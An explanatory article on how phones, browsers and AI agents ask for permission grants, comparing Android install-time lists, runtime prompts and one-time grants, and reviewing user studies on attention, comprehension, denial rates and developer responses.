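# Install-time, runtime and one-time permission grants on phones, in browsers and for AI agents

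## What is a permission grant, and how did the ways of asking for one change?

On phones and in web browsers, a permission is a rule that software needs approval before it uses a given resource or takes a given action, such as reading the contacts list or switching on the microphone. The platform (the operating system or browser) enforces the rule and records each approval as a grant. Since 2008, phone and browser makers have tried several ways of asking people for grants. Early Android phones showed a list of permissions before installation, iPhones and browsers showed prompts while the software was running, and later phones added approvals that expire. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, now show people similar prompts, often with similar buttons such as "Allow once" and "Always allow".

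### Why apps and websites need approval at all

On a traditional desktop computer, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), an account by Google engineers, points out that an attacker on such a machine often doesn't need to bypass any protections. Ransomware can encrypt every file the person could edit, and another program can copy login tokens out of the browser, without breaking the system's rules.

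Android therefore gives each app its own Linux user ID and directory, so a weather app cannot open a messaging app's files. Websites need at least as much containment, because a browser runs a page's code as soon as the page loads, with no installation step where the user could refuse. Chrome on Android draws web pages in a process that has no Android permissions.

But complete isolation would make a lot of software useless. A weather app can't give a local forecast without knowing the phone's location. So the platform keeps sensitive resources behind its own services, which provide access only under certain conditions. For example, when an app requests a location, Android's location service checks whether that app's user ID holds the location permission. Someone must decide beforehand whether to grant that permission, and the platform is badly placed to decide alone, because the same person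 may be willing to share their location with a weather app but not with a flashlight app.

Android's engineers regard asking the user as a fallback. In their guide for platform developers, in a copy hosted by the Android variant AICP, they warn that users often cannot choose well when asked at the wrong time and without context. They recommend designs that avoid exposing private data. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a rule that requires consent from the app's developer and the platform as well as the user.

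### The five parts of a grant

A grant's scope has five parts: the requester, the action or resource, the items covered, the conditions, and the duration. In the weather app's case, the requester is the app and the resource is the phone's location. The items might be the exact position or only an approximate area. The condition might be that the app is in use, and the duration might be one session or until somebody revokes the grant.

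A permission grant can cover more than it seems to. It applies to the whole app, including code that other companies wrote. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) notes that advertising and analytics libraries run with the same privileges as the app that contains them, so if a weather app can read the phone's location, an advertising library inside it can too. Access granted while an app is "in use" can also continue when the app is off the screen, because Android counts an app as in use while it runs a service with a permanent notification. Users can often narrow what they share, for example by turning off Precise Location for an individual iPhone app.

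The five deliberately leave out purpose, because a platform can decide whether an app receives a set of coordinates but has much less control over what the developer's server does with them afterwards. *Intent-Aware Permission Architecture* (2022) compares app permissions with consent in medicine and argues that proper disclosure covers the kind of data, the type of access, the purpose and the scope, whereas Android discloses only the kind of data. The paper is right about purpose, though its claim is slightly unfair to recent versions of Android, whose location prompt also offers a choice of duration.

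The web had the same gap from the start. In *geolocation in Firefox 3.5*, the Firefox engineer Doug Turner (2009) introduced location sharing and listed the privacy rules that a standards group had proposed for websites. One rule was that a site should use a person's location only for the task for which they provided it. Turner called these rules "voluntary suggestions". A requester's stated reason for requesting a permission, called its rationale, may well be true, but it is a promise and not part of the grant.

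### One weather app, several ways of asking

An install-time permission is one that a person approves as part of a list before the software is installed. In 2011, for example, the developer of an Android weather app declared every permission the app used in a file packaged with it. According to *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues), a person who pressed "Download" in Google's app store then saw a final page listing those permissions. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, any number of which could be on the list. The person could only accept them all or cancel the installation, so they could not install the weather app without giving it their location. Only 17% of the participants in that study paid attention to the list. *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who changed their minds later had to uninstall the app.

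A runtime prompt is a question shown when running software requests a resource. The person installs the weather app, opens it and taps something like "my location" before having to decide. On Android 6.0 and later, the app first checks whether it already has the permission. If it doesn't, it calls a system function, and the system displays the dialog and returns the answer to the app. In *Permissions on Android*, Google advises developers to ask as late as possible, when the person has started the action that needs the permission. Developers still choose when to ask, and the Android Open Source Project mentions asking at launch as one possibility.

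Under ask-on-first-use, the system asks the user when an app first requests access and applies the answer to later requests. Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6* describe this behavior for contacts, where the prompt appears only the first time an app requests access and later calls use the existing permission. If the weather app worked this way, a user who allowed access on Monday would not be asked again on Friday. This is a standing grant, which lasts until someone or something revokes it, whereas a one-time grant ends with the current use or session.

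"Runtime" refers to when permission is requested, and "one-time" refers to how long the permission lasts. People easily confuse the two, partly because they sound like terms in the same series. Apple's developer reference page *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()* describes a runtime prompt for location that has three possible outcomes on a current iPhone. "Allow While Using App" creates an authorization that does not expire. "Allow Once" creates one that expires when the app is no longer in use, after which the app's status returns to "not determined" and the app can ask again. "Don't Allow" prevents the app from asking again.

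A person who taps "Allow While Using App" in a weather app has agreed to let it read their location each time they use it, with no end date. Both this permission and a refusal last until somebody changes the setting.

| How the weather app got its location | When the question came | Condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time list, Android 5.1 and earlier | Before installation | None | Normally until the person uninstalls the app |
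| "Allow", Android 6.0 to 9 | While the app is running | None | Until revoked |
| "Allow While Using App", iOS 13 and later | While the app is running | App in use | Until revoked |
| "Allow Once", iOS 13 and later | While the app is running | App in use | Until the app is no longer in use |

An app cannot easily tell the grants in the last two rows apart. iOS reports the same status to the app after "Allow Once" as after a lasting approval, according to *Adapting to the new 'allow just once' location permission in iOS 13*, a guide from the software company Q42.

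### From 2008 to 2020

Install-time lists and runtime prompts are about equally old. The first commercial Android phone, released in 2008, listed permissions at install time. Apple began offering location services in January of that year, and by July an iPhone owner was complaining on Apple's support forum that the question appeared "every time" they opened a location-aware app or the camera. They compared it to the Windows security warnings that Apple's advertisements had mocked (Linux_insidev2, 2008, *X would like to use your current location, accept or deny*). According to an early iPad manual, Safari Books Online's *Resetting Location Services*, the dialog would "eventually" stop appearing once users had allowed access, which suggests that early prompts repeated for a while before the answer became a standing grant.

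Apple described a firmer rule in 2011. In *Testimony of Dr. Guy “Bud” Tribble*, Tribble (2011) told a US Senate subcommittee that iOS required express consent the first time any app requested a location. The dialog offered "Don't Allow" and "OK", and no app, including Apple's own, could bypass it. Since iOS 4, users had been able to withdraw consent later through a switch for each app.

Browsers began asking for permission to share a user's location in 2009. In April, Google (2009) announced that its location service would supply Firefox 3.5, which used a new web standard for sharing a location with the user's permission. Turner described the options in the Firefox prompt as "to allow or not, and to remember or not". Firefox thus let users decide whether to share their location separately from whether the browser should remember their answer, about ten years before phone systems added a one-time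 option to their own location prompts. In June, Gruber (2009) noticed that iPhone OS 3.0 prompted for the website m.flickr.com just as it did for native apps.

The iPhone's prompts came at a better moment than Android's list, but they covered far less. Before iOS 6, apps needed explicit consent only for location, according to SC Media's *Apple changes app permissions in iOS 6*. The consequence became public in February 2012, when the developer Arun Thampi found that the social app Path had been sending his address book to its servers without permission (Jelea, 2012, *iOS 6 Tightens Grip on Apps` Access to Personal Data*). Later that year, iOS 6 extended the prompts to contacts, calendars, reminders and photos.

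Android switched to asking for permissions at runtime with version 6.0 in 2015. Mayrhofer and colleagues call the change "a direct result of the realization" that users were not equipped to decide at installation. People could now grant one permission and refuse another, and revoke a grant in the settings. But grants that people had made under Android 5 survived the upgrade, and apps written for older versions still received every permission on their list at installation, although people could now revoke them individually.

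The next changes let people limit when an app could use a permission and for how long. In 2019, Android 10 let people restrict location access to the time an app is in use, and iOS 13 introduced "Allow Once". Android's one-time option, "Only this time", began with Android 11 for location, microphone and camera, according to Google's documentation, although Solanki and colleagues date it to Android 10. The Android Developers Blog (2020) presented it as the next step after Android 10's location limit. Android Developers also describe an automatic reset in Android 11, which removes sensitive permissions from apps that people have not used for a few months.

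### What Android still grants without a question

Android 6.0 put only some permissions behind a prompt. The system sorts permissions by protection level. "Dangerous" is Android's label for those that need a runtime prompt, such as location, contacts, calendar and camera. Google considers "normal" permissions less risky, and Android still grants them automatically at installation. These include setting the wallpaper, making the phone vibrate and using the network. An app store may list them on the app's page, but users don't have to approve them.

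Two other kinds of permission don't use the ordinary prompt. Android grants signature permissions automatically, but only to apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defines the permission. For particularly powerful abilities, such as drawing over other apps, the user has to turn on access in the settings.

*Aper* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted 55 normal and 25 dangerous permissions in Android 6.0, and 63 normal and 31 dangerous in Android 11. Leaving aside signature permissions, which ordinary developers mostly cannot use, about two in three permissions are normal and never produce a prompt.

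Network access is the permission that matters most here. Android moved it to the normal level in version 5.1, and Solanki and colleagues call it debatable whether the move did any good. There is a fair case for it, since nearly every app uses the network and a question that always gets the same answer is of little use. But because no second question follows about sending the location somewhere, the person's answer to the weather app's prompt in effect decides both whether the app may read the location and whether it may send it.

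### Habituation

The reason for not asking about everything is habituation, the decline in attention to a message that is seen repeatedly. Mayrhofer and colleagues put avoiding it first among their principles for user consent. They write that with a yes/no prompt for every action, people "become blind to the prompts due to their regularity". Habituation is different from not understanding the question, because a habituated person might understand it, and might even refuse, if they were still reading it. It is also different from annoyance, because an annoyed person can still notice the dialog, as the iPhone owner who complained in 2008 plainly did.

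Android groups related permissions, such as sending and receiving text messages, so that one dialog can cover them. Since Android 11, tapping "Deny" a second time for the same permission stops the prompt from appearing again, which removes an app's incentive to keep asking until the person gives in.

Habituation matters most directly for how long a grant lasts, because shorter grants mean more prompts. Suppose someone opens the weather app twice a day, each opening counts as a new session, and the person always picks "Allow Once". They will see 730 prompts in a year and probably give the last hundred little thought. With "Allow While Using App", they see one prompt and may actually read it, but their answer has to be right for all 730 uses.

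## Did people read and understand install-time permission lists?

Google chose install-time lists partly because a list shown once per app should cause less habituation than a question at every use. In 2011, Felt and colleagues tested whether Android users read the list, understood it and acted on it. Most didn't, though a minority did fairly well.

### How the researchers tested the lists

The study followed Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, which breaks a person's response to a warning into steps. The person has to notice the warning, look at it long enough to read it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk, and act. A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant, so even a perfectly worded list doesn't help someone who never looks at it. The researchers measured attention, comprehension and behavior. They left out belief and motivation because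 most people had already failed at the earlier steps.

In September 2011, 308 Android users in the US and Canada answered a survey on their phones in exchange for a free MP3. In October, 25 people from the San Francisco Bay Area took part in what the researchers called a laboratory study, held in a coffee shop. For $60, they installed apps on their own phones while two researchers watched. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security, to avoid prompting anyone to look at the permissions.

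Neither the survey respondents nor the laboratory participants represent Android users in general. Advertisements inside apps brought 31,984 visitors to the survey, but only 350 finished it. The laboratory participants answered a Craigslist advertisement, and the researchers accepted only people who had the newest version of Google's app store. The two recruiting methods probably didn't bias the results in the same direction, so findings that appear in both studies are somewhat more credible. But the laboratory study had only 25 participants, so each person accounts for four percentage points in its results.

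### Who looked at the list

When asked what they had looked at before deciding to download their most recent app, 17.5% of survey respondents ticked "permissions". In the laboratory, participants had to find and install a coupon app while describing what they were doing. The researchers counted them as having looked at the permissions if they mentioned them at the time or could describe them in detail afterwards. Four of 24 (17%) did, not counting one participant who was excluded for never having installed an app without help. The close match is partly luck, since the laboratory figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 37%.

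Ten of the other participants knew about the list but ignored it on this occasion. Three of them said they used to look at it and had stopped, which sounds like habituation. The remaining ten, or 42% of all participants, did not know the list existed, so better wording would not help people like them. Two of these ten had mistaken the page for legal terms.

At about the same time, Kelley and colleagues interviewed 20 Android users for *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012). They concluded that people generally viewed and read the permission screens but did not understand them. Felt and colleagues note that these interviews did not address attention or behavior, so the Felt study's observations are better evidence about who reads the list. The interviews are more useful for learning what users believed, which the Felt study did not cover. Interviewees thought that app stores tested apps and rejected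 bad ones, which would give them little reason to read a list of permissions. According to Felt and colleagues, Google did not review Android apps at the time.

### What people thought the permissions meant

Each survey respondent answered three quiz questions, drawn at random from a set of 11. Each question showed a permission as it appeared in the store and listed four things it might allow. Respondents could tick more than one. One question was about the permission to make calls, which the store displayed under the large heading "Services that cost you money", with the smaller label "Directly call phone numbers".

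| Answer | Correct? | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Place phone calls | Yes | 35.3% |
| Charge purchases to your credit card | No | 31.8% |
| See who you have made calls to | No | 16.5% |
| Send text messages | No | 12.9% |
| None of these | No | 18.8% |
| I don't know | No | 18.8% |

To get the question right, respondents had to tick only "Place phone calls", and 19% did. Almost as many people ticked the credit card answer as the correct one. The heading, which was in much larger type than the label, suggests credit cards, though nothing in the label does. Many people probably read only the heading.

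Only eight of 302 respondents, just under 3%, answered all three questions correctly. This well-known figure understates how much people understood. Someone who gets each question right half the time will get all three right only one time in eight, and most of the questions required people to find more than one correct option. On average, respondents got 21% of their questions fully right, and 53% of all answers included at least one correct choice. The researchers themselves had trouble with the camera question. They wrote it assuming that the permission covered only taking pictures, and later discovered that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission.

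The researchers expected people to do better with a familiar app, so they asked the laboratory participants to explain the permissions of one they had recently used. The average participant explained 39% of them correctly. The researchers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

Android apps couldn't send text messages without a specific permission. The question about texting was hard because people had to know this permission existed to notice that it was missing from the list, and Android had too many permissions for anyone to remember. Of the 21 participants whose apps lacked the permission, 11 thought their app could send messages. One of the 11 had some experience as an Android developer and reasoned that two other permissions probably included texting.

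Six participants correctly explained at least 70% of their app's permissions. Five of the six had also looked at permission lists, during the study or before it. The list could plausibly help these five, who made up 20% of the laboratory group and had no formal technical education.

### How many people canceled an installation

In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to install an app because of its permissions. The researchers asked the laboratory participants the same question, then asked those who said yes which app it was and what they had objected to. Five of the 25 (20%) could describe what happened. One of them had rejected a social networking app for fear that it would post their exact location. Two more said yes but could not give any details to confirm it.

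The survey figure of 57% is probably too high, because the question came after the permission quiz and the "yes" answers were at the top of the list. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap, but the 57% is not a reliable measure of what people did.

Canceling an installation doesn't show that someone understood the permission list. Two of the five participants who described a cancellation explained permissions very badly, and one of them explained none correctly. Only two of the 25 participants had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and canceled an installation because of them.

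People still seem to overstate how often they check app permissions. Google Play still lists each app's permissions, but a person has to open the app's full description and follow another link to see them. Yet when Xiang, Pei and Yue surveyed 190 American Android users for *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), 61% agreed that they had often reviewed this list before installing an app.

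The same participants then spent an average of nine minutes with one app's permission list in a simulated store, far longer than anyone would in real life. Reading the list this carefully seems to worry people more than it informs them. The share concerned about the app's privacy risks rose from 37%, after reading only its description, to 63% after reading the list. But only 37% could identify with at least 80% accuracy what data the app collected, compared with 76% when they used Google's newer "data safety" summary.

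### Why the lists failed

Google could have fixed the vague headings without giving up the list. In the laboratory, 29% of participants' explanations were too broad, and nearly all of these errors came from the category heading. For example, access to contacts appeared under "Personal Information", and one participant thought this included passwords. Such overestimates are also harmful, because someone who thinks every app gets dangerous access has no reason to read the permissions of any particular app. Felt and colleagues recommended naming the risk instead of the resource, so "full Internet access" might become "use your data plan".

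The lists also included too many harmless permissions. About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about location because so many apps requested it. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) later measured this kind of decline in a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps. By the end, according to an account from the Fox School of Business, 55% of those who saw an unchanging warning were still behaving safely, compared with nearly 80% of those whose warnings varied in appearance. So asking only at installation does not prevent habituation if people install enough apps. Varying the design helps, but it seems better to drop warnings about harmless permissions, which requires a way to decide which permissions users need to be asked about.

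The timing of install-time permission lists was a problem that better wording could not fix. When the list appeared, people had already chosen the app and mostly decided to install it. They also hadn't used it yet, so they couldn't tell which feature needed the microphone or whether they would ever use that feature.

The last problem was that people had to accept every permission or give up the app. *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, by Egelman, Felt and Wagner, considers someone trying to avoid apps that require text messaging. This might be sensible, because in an earlier survey 73% of malware used text messaging, compared with 3% of legitimate apps. The person has to search for an app, open its description, continue to the permissions, find the warning, go back to the search results and start again with another app, which may well request the same permission.

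Two experiments in the same work suggest that people cared more about permissions than their behavior in the store implied. In the first, 483 Americans saw four apps side by side, priced from $0.49 to $1.99. The cheapest requested internet access, location and audio recording, while the most expensive requested only internet access. Although 44% chose the cheapest, 25% said they would pay $1.50 more for the app with the fewest permissions.

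In the second experiment, 353 Android users saw a single app and said how much money they would want for installing it. Requests for contacts raised the amount, but requests for location or photos made no detectable difference. The two experiments differed in more than layout, and nobody in the first one bought anything, so the 25% is an upper bound. Still, users will find it hard to act on a preference for fewer permissions when the store shows one app at a time and the only way to refuse is to start over.

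An obvious remedy is to let people refuse permissions one by one. Felt and colleagues advised against this until people understood permissions better, because it would complicate the interface without giving them more real control. This seems too pessimistic, because someone who misunderstands the contacts permission will also misjudge it in a bundle, where refusing it by mistake means giving up the whole app.

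### Could an attentive minority protect everyone else?

Permission lists may have been useful even if most people ignored them. The few who understood permissions could write bad reviews of apps that requested too many, and everyone else could read the reviews. The informed-minority hypothesis in law and economics is a similar idea about contracts. As *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) describes it, a minority of buyers who pay attention to the terms is enough to stop sellers in a competitive market from using unfavorable ones.

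Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement. A much larger share, 17%, looked at Android's permission list.

Many people would have seen warnings about permissions in app reviews. In the laboratory study, 22 of 25 participants considered reviews when choosing an app, and six said they had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. But Ha and Wagner (2013), in *Do Android users write about electric sheep?*, found that only 1% of the Google Play reviews they sampled mentioned permissions.

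A much larger automated analysis, *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (Akgul, Peddinti and colleagues, 2024), found an even lower share of complaints about permissions. Across about 2 billion reviews, the share concerning privacy rose from 0.5% in 2013 to 0.8% in early 2023, while complaints about permissions fell from 19% to 8% of those privacy reviews. Permission complaints therefore fell from roughly one in 1,000 of all reviews to one in 1,600. Android's permission system improved in those years, which may explain some of the decline.

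Rare reviews could still protect people if developers responded to them. In *Short Text, Large Effect*, Nguyen, Derr and colleagues examined 4.5 million reviews of apps with at least 50 million downloads each. They found 5,527 reviews about security or privacy, and in 61% of cases a later version of the app, usually the next one, contained a relevant improvement, such as dropping a permission. This is the best evidence for the defense, and it suggests that a few complaints can lead developers to improve an app.

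This evidence is weaker than it looks. Developers may have planned many of these changes anyway, and only about a quarter of the privacy improvements the researchers detected followed a review of this kind. The researchers also report that the share of such reviews predicts an improvement with an odds ratio of 13. If that share runs from 0 to 1, as their definition implies, the ratio compares an app with no privacy reviews to one with only privacy reviews. An increase of one percentage point would raise the odds by only about 3%. An obscure app may also have too few reviewers for reviews to prompt such changes.

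Reviewers' complaints also depend on what the platform shows them. Nguyen and colleagues found 228 complaints about network access in reviews of apps that used install-time lists, but 38 in reviews of apps built for Android 6 or later, where the system no longer showed that permission by default. Apps with runtime prompts nevertheless received 1.46 times as many security and privacy reviews overall.

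## Did runtime prompts lead to better decisions?

With runtime prompts, Android users could decide while using an app and refuse one permission without giving up the rest. Whether their decisions improved depends on what counts as better. People might refuse more requests, make choices closer to their own wishes, or better understand what they are granting. Developers might also request less data because people can refuse. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, people might refuse more often because the prompts annoy them, without understanding permissions any better.

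The denial rate, the share of permission requests that people refuse, is a poor measure of how good their decisions are, though researchers often report it because software can record it automatically. Suppose someone sees ten prompts and would, on reflection, want to refuse two of them. Their denial rate is 20% if they refuse those two and get every answer right, but it is also 20% if they refuse two others and get four answers wrong. The rate can also fall because of an improvement. If developers drop the two unwanted requests, the same person sees eight prompts, accepts them all and has a denial rate of zero.

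Install-time lists also have no comparable refusal rate, because people could not refuse permissions individually. Any refusals under runtime prompts are therefore an increase, so "more refusals" is a very easy test to pass.

### How often people refused

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Americans for six weeks. Participants installed a research app on their own phones, which ran Android 6.0 or later. The app detected their answers to permission prompts and, right after some of these answers, asked for their reasons. The researchers presented the project as a study of how people use apps and didn't mention privacy until the final survey. Participants refused 16% of about 2,700 requests, and nearly half of them refused at least once.

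*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Each participant kept the research app for 30 days between November 2019 and May 2020. Together, they made about 36,000 decisions and refused 16.7% of requests.

Cao and colleagues conclude from the two figures that the overall rate had barely changed. However, the figures are similar partly by coincidence. The first study included only Americans, and the Americans in the second study refused just 12%, a quarter lower than the rate in the first. This drop may not be a real change over time, because one team recruited from a company's list of research volunteers and the other through online advertisements.

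Denial rates varied by permission. In the larger study, people refused 30% of requests for the microphone, 25% for the calendar, 19% for contacts, 15% for location and 12% for storage. The microphone also had the highest denial rate in the earlier study, at 23%.

Refusal rates also varied by country, from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina. Participants in India and South Africa behaved much like the Americans, while those in Canada, France and Spain refused more often. Hong Kong had a higher rate, 33%, but the researchers left it out of the comparison because they had recruited only 20 women there. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers paid everyone $10, which is worth much more in some countries than in others and probably attracted different kinds of people.

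Both studies probably underestimate how often Android users in general refuse. All participants had agreed to let a research app monitor their screens for permission prompts, which people who dislike sharing data are less likely to do. Some refusals also never reached the system. Certain apps show their own screen, called a pre-prompt, before the system's prompt, and if the person taps "Not now", the app may not make the official request. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals among the English-language messages they checked. Counting these would raise their denial rate to about 18%.

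### Did the answers match what people wanted?

The reasons people gave were mostly sensible. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants could tick several reasons for each decision. For 68% of grants, they said they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission, and for 32% that they trusted the developer. They ticked "I wanted the permission screen to go away" for only 10%, though people may not like to admit this. The main reasons for refusing were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41% of refusals), that it would probably work without it (40%) and that they could always grant it later (40%).

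Cao and colleagues got similar answers. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), a study of developers and users, also reports that users base their decisions mainly on how a permission relates to the app.

The third reason for refusing matters most for comparing the two systems. With a runtime prompt, unlike an install-time list, someone can say no, see whether the app still works, and change their mind if it doesn't.

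A more direct test is whether people refuse requests that surprise them. After each surveyed decision, Cao and colleagues asked participants whether they had expected the request. Participants refused 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones. After the researchers controlled for permission type, country and several other factors, the odds of refusal were still more than three times as high for unexpected requests.

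This shows that people were paying some attention, since someone who taps "Allow" automatically would treat both kinds of request alike. But they still granted 73% of the requests that surprised them, and these grants made up about a fifth of all surveyed decisions. Some were surely reasonable, because a surprising request can still make sense once it appears.

Cao and colleagues also asked people, right after they had installed an app, which permissions they expected it to need. This allows a rough comparison between asking at install time and asking at runtime. People predicted badly. For location, they were correct in only 20% of cases. In 68%, they expected a request that the app did not make during the study, and in the other 12%, the app made a request they had not expected.

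These early expectations were also less closely related to what people later decided. People refused 14.2% of the requests they had not predicted at installation and 10.2% of those they had. That is a gap of four percentage points, compared with almost 15 for expectations at the time of the prompt. In a quarter of the cases where the researchers had both answers, the person had not predicted the request at installation but expected it by the time it appeared.

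This is good evidence that people know more about an app's needs once they are using it, although the difference between the two gaps is probably exaggerated. The researchers asked the second question after people had answered the prompt, and someone who has just refused a request may justify the refusal by saying the request was unexpected.

People's feelings about their grants are harder to interpret. In the study by Bonné and colleagues, participants who had just granted a permission said they minded giving the app access 10% of the time. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the existing grants the researchers asked about. The two figures cover different grants, so they don't show that regret tripled. The final survey included apps installed before the study began, and it described the data more specifically, asking for instance about an app seeing their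 pictures instead of using their "storage". Some of the discomfort may come from learning for the first time what a permission covered.

People who care about privacy can also have a low denial rate. Cao and colleagues found that 29% of the 1,027 participants who had each made more than ten decisions scored high on concern about privacy but refused less often than average. These people may not act on their concern, or they may choose their apps carefully and so see fewer requests worth refusing. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because participants with high privacy scores had expected 75% of the requests they received, against 69% for the others. This is fairly weak support because the difference is small and the comparison included all the high scorers, not only those who refused less often than average.

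### What people thought they were granting

In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed four permission prompts to each of 359 paid online respondents, half of them Android users and half iPhone users, and asked for each one what the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% answered all four questions correctly.

This figure, like the 3% in the earlier study of install-time lists, understates what people knew. The results for individual permissions are more informative. Among Android users, 80% answered the location question fully correctly, but only 10% did so for the phone permission and 8% for contacts.

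Android's prompts for the phone and contacts permissions described only part of what each permission covered. The phone prompt asked whether to let the app "make and manage phone calls", but agreeing also let the app read the IMEI, a unique number that can be used to track the phone. Only 24% of respondents knew this. The same share knew that access to contacts included the email address of their Google account.

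People also overestimated what permissions allowed. About 41% of Android respondents thought camera access would let an app read existing photos and videos, which required a separate permission. More than 60% of respondents on each platform ticked at least one thing that a permission did not allow.

Part of the problem is that each Android prompt covers a group of permissions in one short sentence, and people tend to notice only the permission it names. Better wording can help. More than 80% of the iPhone users understood that "Always Allow" let an app read their location in the background, probably because the button beside it offered access "only while using the app".

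Misunderstandings like these may affect what people decide. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people whether they would grant permissions to three imaginary apps, then tested whether they understood those permissions. In five of six comparisons, people who understood the permission were less likely to grant it, and three of the differences were statistically significant. For example, 58% of the Android users who understood the calendar permission granted it to a ride-sharing app, compared with 66% of those who didn't. People who know more about permissions may also be more cautious in general, so it isn't clear that teaching the others would change their answers.

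Even someone who understands a prompt may later forget what they chose. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, followed 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks in 2022 and regularly asked them whether an app on their phone currently had a specific permission.

| Actual state | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| App had the permission | 49% | 21% | 30% |
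| App did not have it | 34% | 31% | 36% |

Excluding "I don't know" answers, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results measure memory, not the quality of the original decisions, which may have been good. Participants had probably never made a decision about many of the missing permissions, because an app also lacks any permission it hasn't yet asked for. The 21% of cases where an app had access that its user believed it lacked are more worrying, because people are unlikely to withdraw a grant they don't know about.

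Prange and colleagues recorded 1,802 permission revocations over two weeks, about 14 per participant. They asked participants to explain 682 of them. In 52% of these cases, participants said they didn't need the feature. They mentioned privacy in 31%, and in 20% they said they hadn't thought about it.

Fourteen revocations in two weeks is probably far more than people make deliberately. The researchers counted reading and writing files as separate permissions, for example, and Android itself may have withdrawn some grants. Most participants who had used Android's permission settings said they did so less than once a month. In interviews by Shen and colleagues, only two of 20 people regularly reviewed their settings. When the others looked at theirs with the researchers, some were quickly surprised, and five of the 20 noticed a permission they had not expected an app to have.

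### What developers did

For about three years, Google let developers put off the new system by continuing to build their apps for older versions of Android. Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, used this period to study how developers reacted. Every month from April 2016 to March 2018, they recorded which permissions 13,599 popular apps requested and whether each had moved to runtime prompts.

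A permission counted as essential if more than 75% of similar apps requested it. By this test, location is essential for navigation apps, but the call log is not. Apps with more non-essential permissions moved to runtime prompts later, while the number of essential permissions made no difference. These apps had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which left the permission system unchanged. This suggests that their developers were trying to avoid the prompts, apparently because they expected people to refuse requests that had little to do with the app.

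The delays affected many users. In the summer of 2018, Shen and colleagues collected data from 4,636 people who had installed an app for checking permissions, and found that 62% had at least one app that still used the old system. Most of these apps were still maintained, and 28 of the 40 most common had been updated in the previous three months. In a separate survey of 180 Android users, 38% wrongly believed that such an app would ask them again after installation. These people might accept the list because they assumed they could refuse individual permissions later.

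Developers who switched to runtime prompts requested slightly fewer permissions. Mayya and Viswanathan matched 2,628 apps that had switched with similar apps that had not, and compared how their permissions changed. Essential permissions stayed the same, while non-essential ones fell by 6%. The average app had 2.7 of these, so the drop was about one permission for every six apps. The comparison is careful, but the developers chose when to switch. A developer who is rewriting an app for a new version of Android may also remove permissions it no longer uses, whether or not they expect users to refuse them.

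Google also tried warning developers when a permission request looked unnecessary. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes the warning, which Google added in August 2017 to the tool developers use to publish their apps. It appeared when almost none of an app's closest competitors requested the same permission, with a threshold of 1% at first and 3% later. By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 59% of these apps had since dropped at least one permission.

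The warning accounts for at most about 14 percentage points of this success rate, because among apps with equally unusual requests, 45% of those whose developers weren't warned also dropped a permission. Even 14 points may be too high, because the unwarned developers had not received Google's test reports and may have been less attentive in other ways. Developers removed only 20% of the permissions that Google warned them about.

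Still, the warnings show that many developers were requesting unusual permissions two years after runtime prompts arrived, and that some would stop when told. Many such requests may be careless rather than deliberate. Prange and colleagues report that Tahaei and colleagues found that developers are often unsure what a permission covers and request several to make sure their app works smoothly.

### Comparing the two systems

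None of these researchers randomly assigned some people to install-time lists and others to runtime prompts, and Bonné and colleagues call for a more direct comparison. Without one, the best option is to compare their results, and those of Shen and colleagues, with what Felt and colleagues found about install-time lists in 2011.

| | Install-time lists, 2011 | Runtime prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People who had refused | 20% could describe an installation they had canceled because of permissions | 49% refused a permission within six weeks |
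| Attention to permissions when installing an app | 17.5% of people said they had looked at them | Permissions influenced 5% of installations |
| Questions about permissions answered fully correctly | 21% | About 38% (average for ten Android permission groups) |

The first row shows that refusing a permission became easier. The later figure is more than twice the 2011 figure, even though it covers only six weeks and the 2011 figure covers everything participants could remember. The studies differ in too many ways for the exact ratio to mean much.

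The second row suggests a drawback of runtime prompts. People see which permissions an app requests only after installing it, when switching to a competitor takes more effort, so they have less reason to choose between apps on that basis. The loss is probably small, because few people compared apps by their permissions under the old system.

The third row is the least reliable. Understanding may have improved, but the later respondents answered different questions and were paid online workers, who may be better than most people at answering surveys. There is no sign that the shorter runtime prompts made understanding worse.

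The strongest evidence for runtime prompts is that apps lacked much of the access they had requested. Prange and colleagues recorded the state of every permission on participants' phones at the start of their study. Apps had requested 77,079 permissions, all of which they would have received with an install-time list, but 52% were not granted. The share not granted was 58% for the camera and 56% for recording audio.

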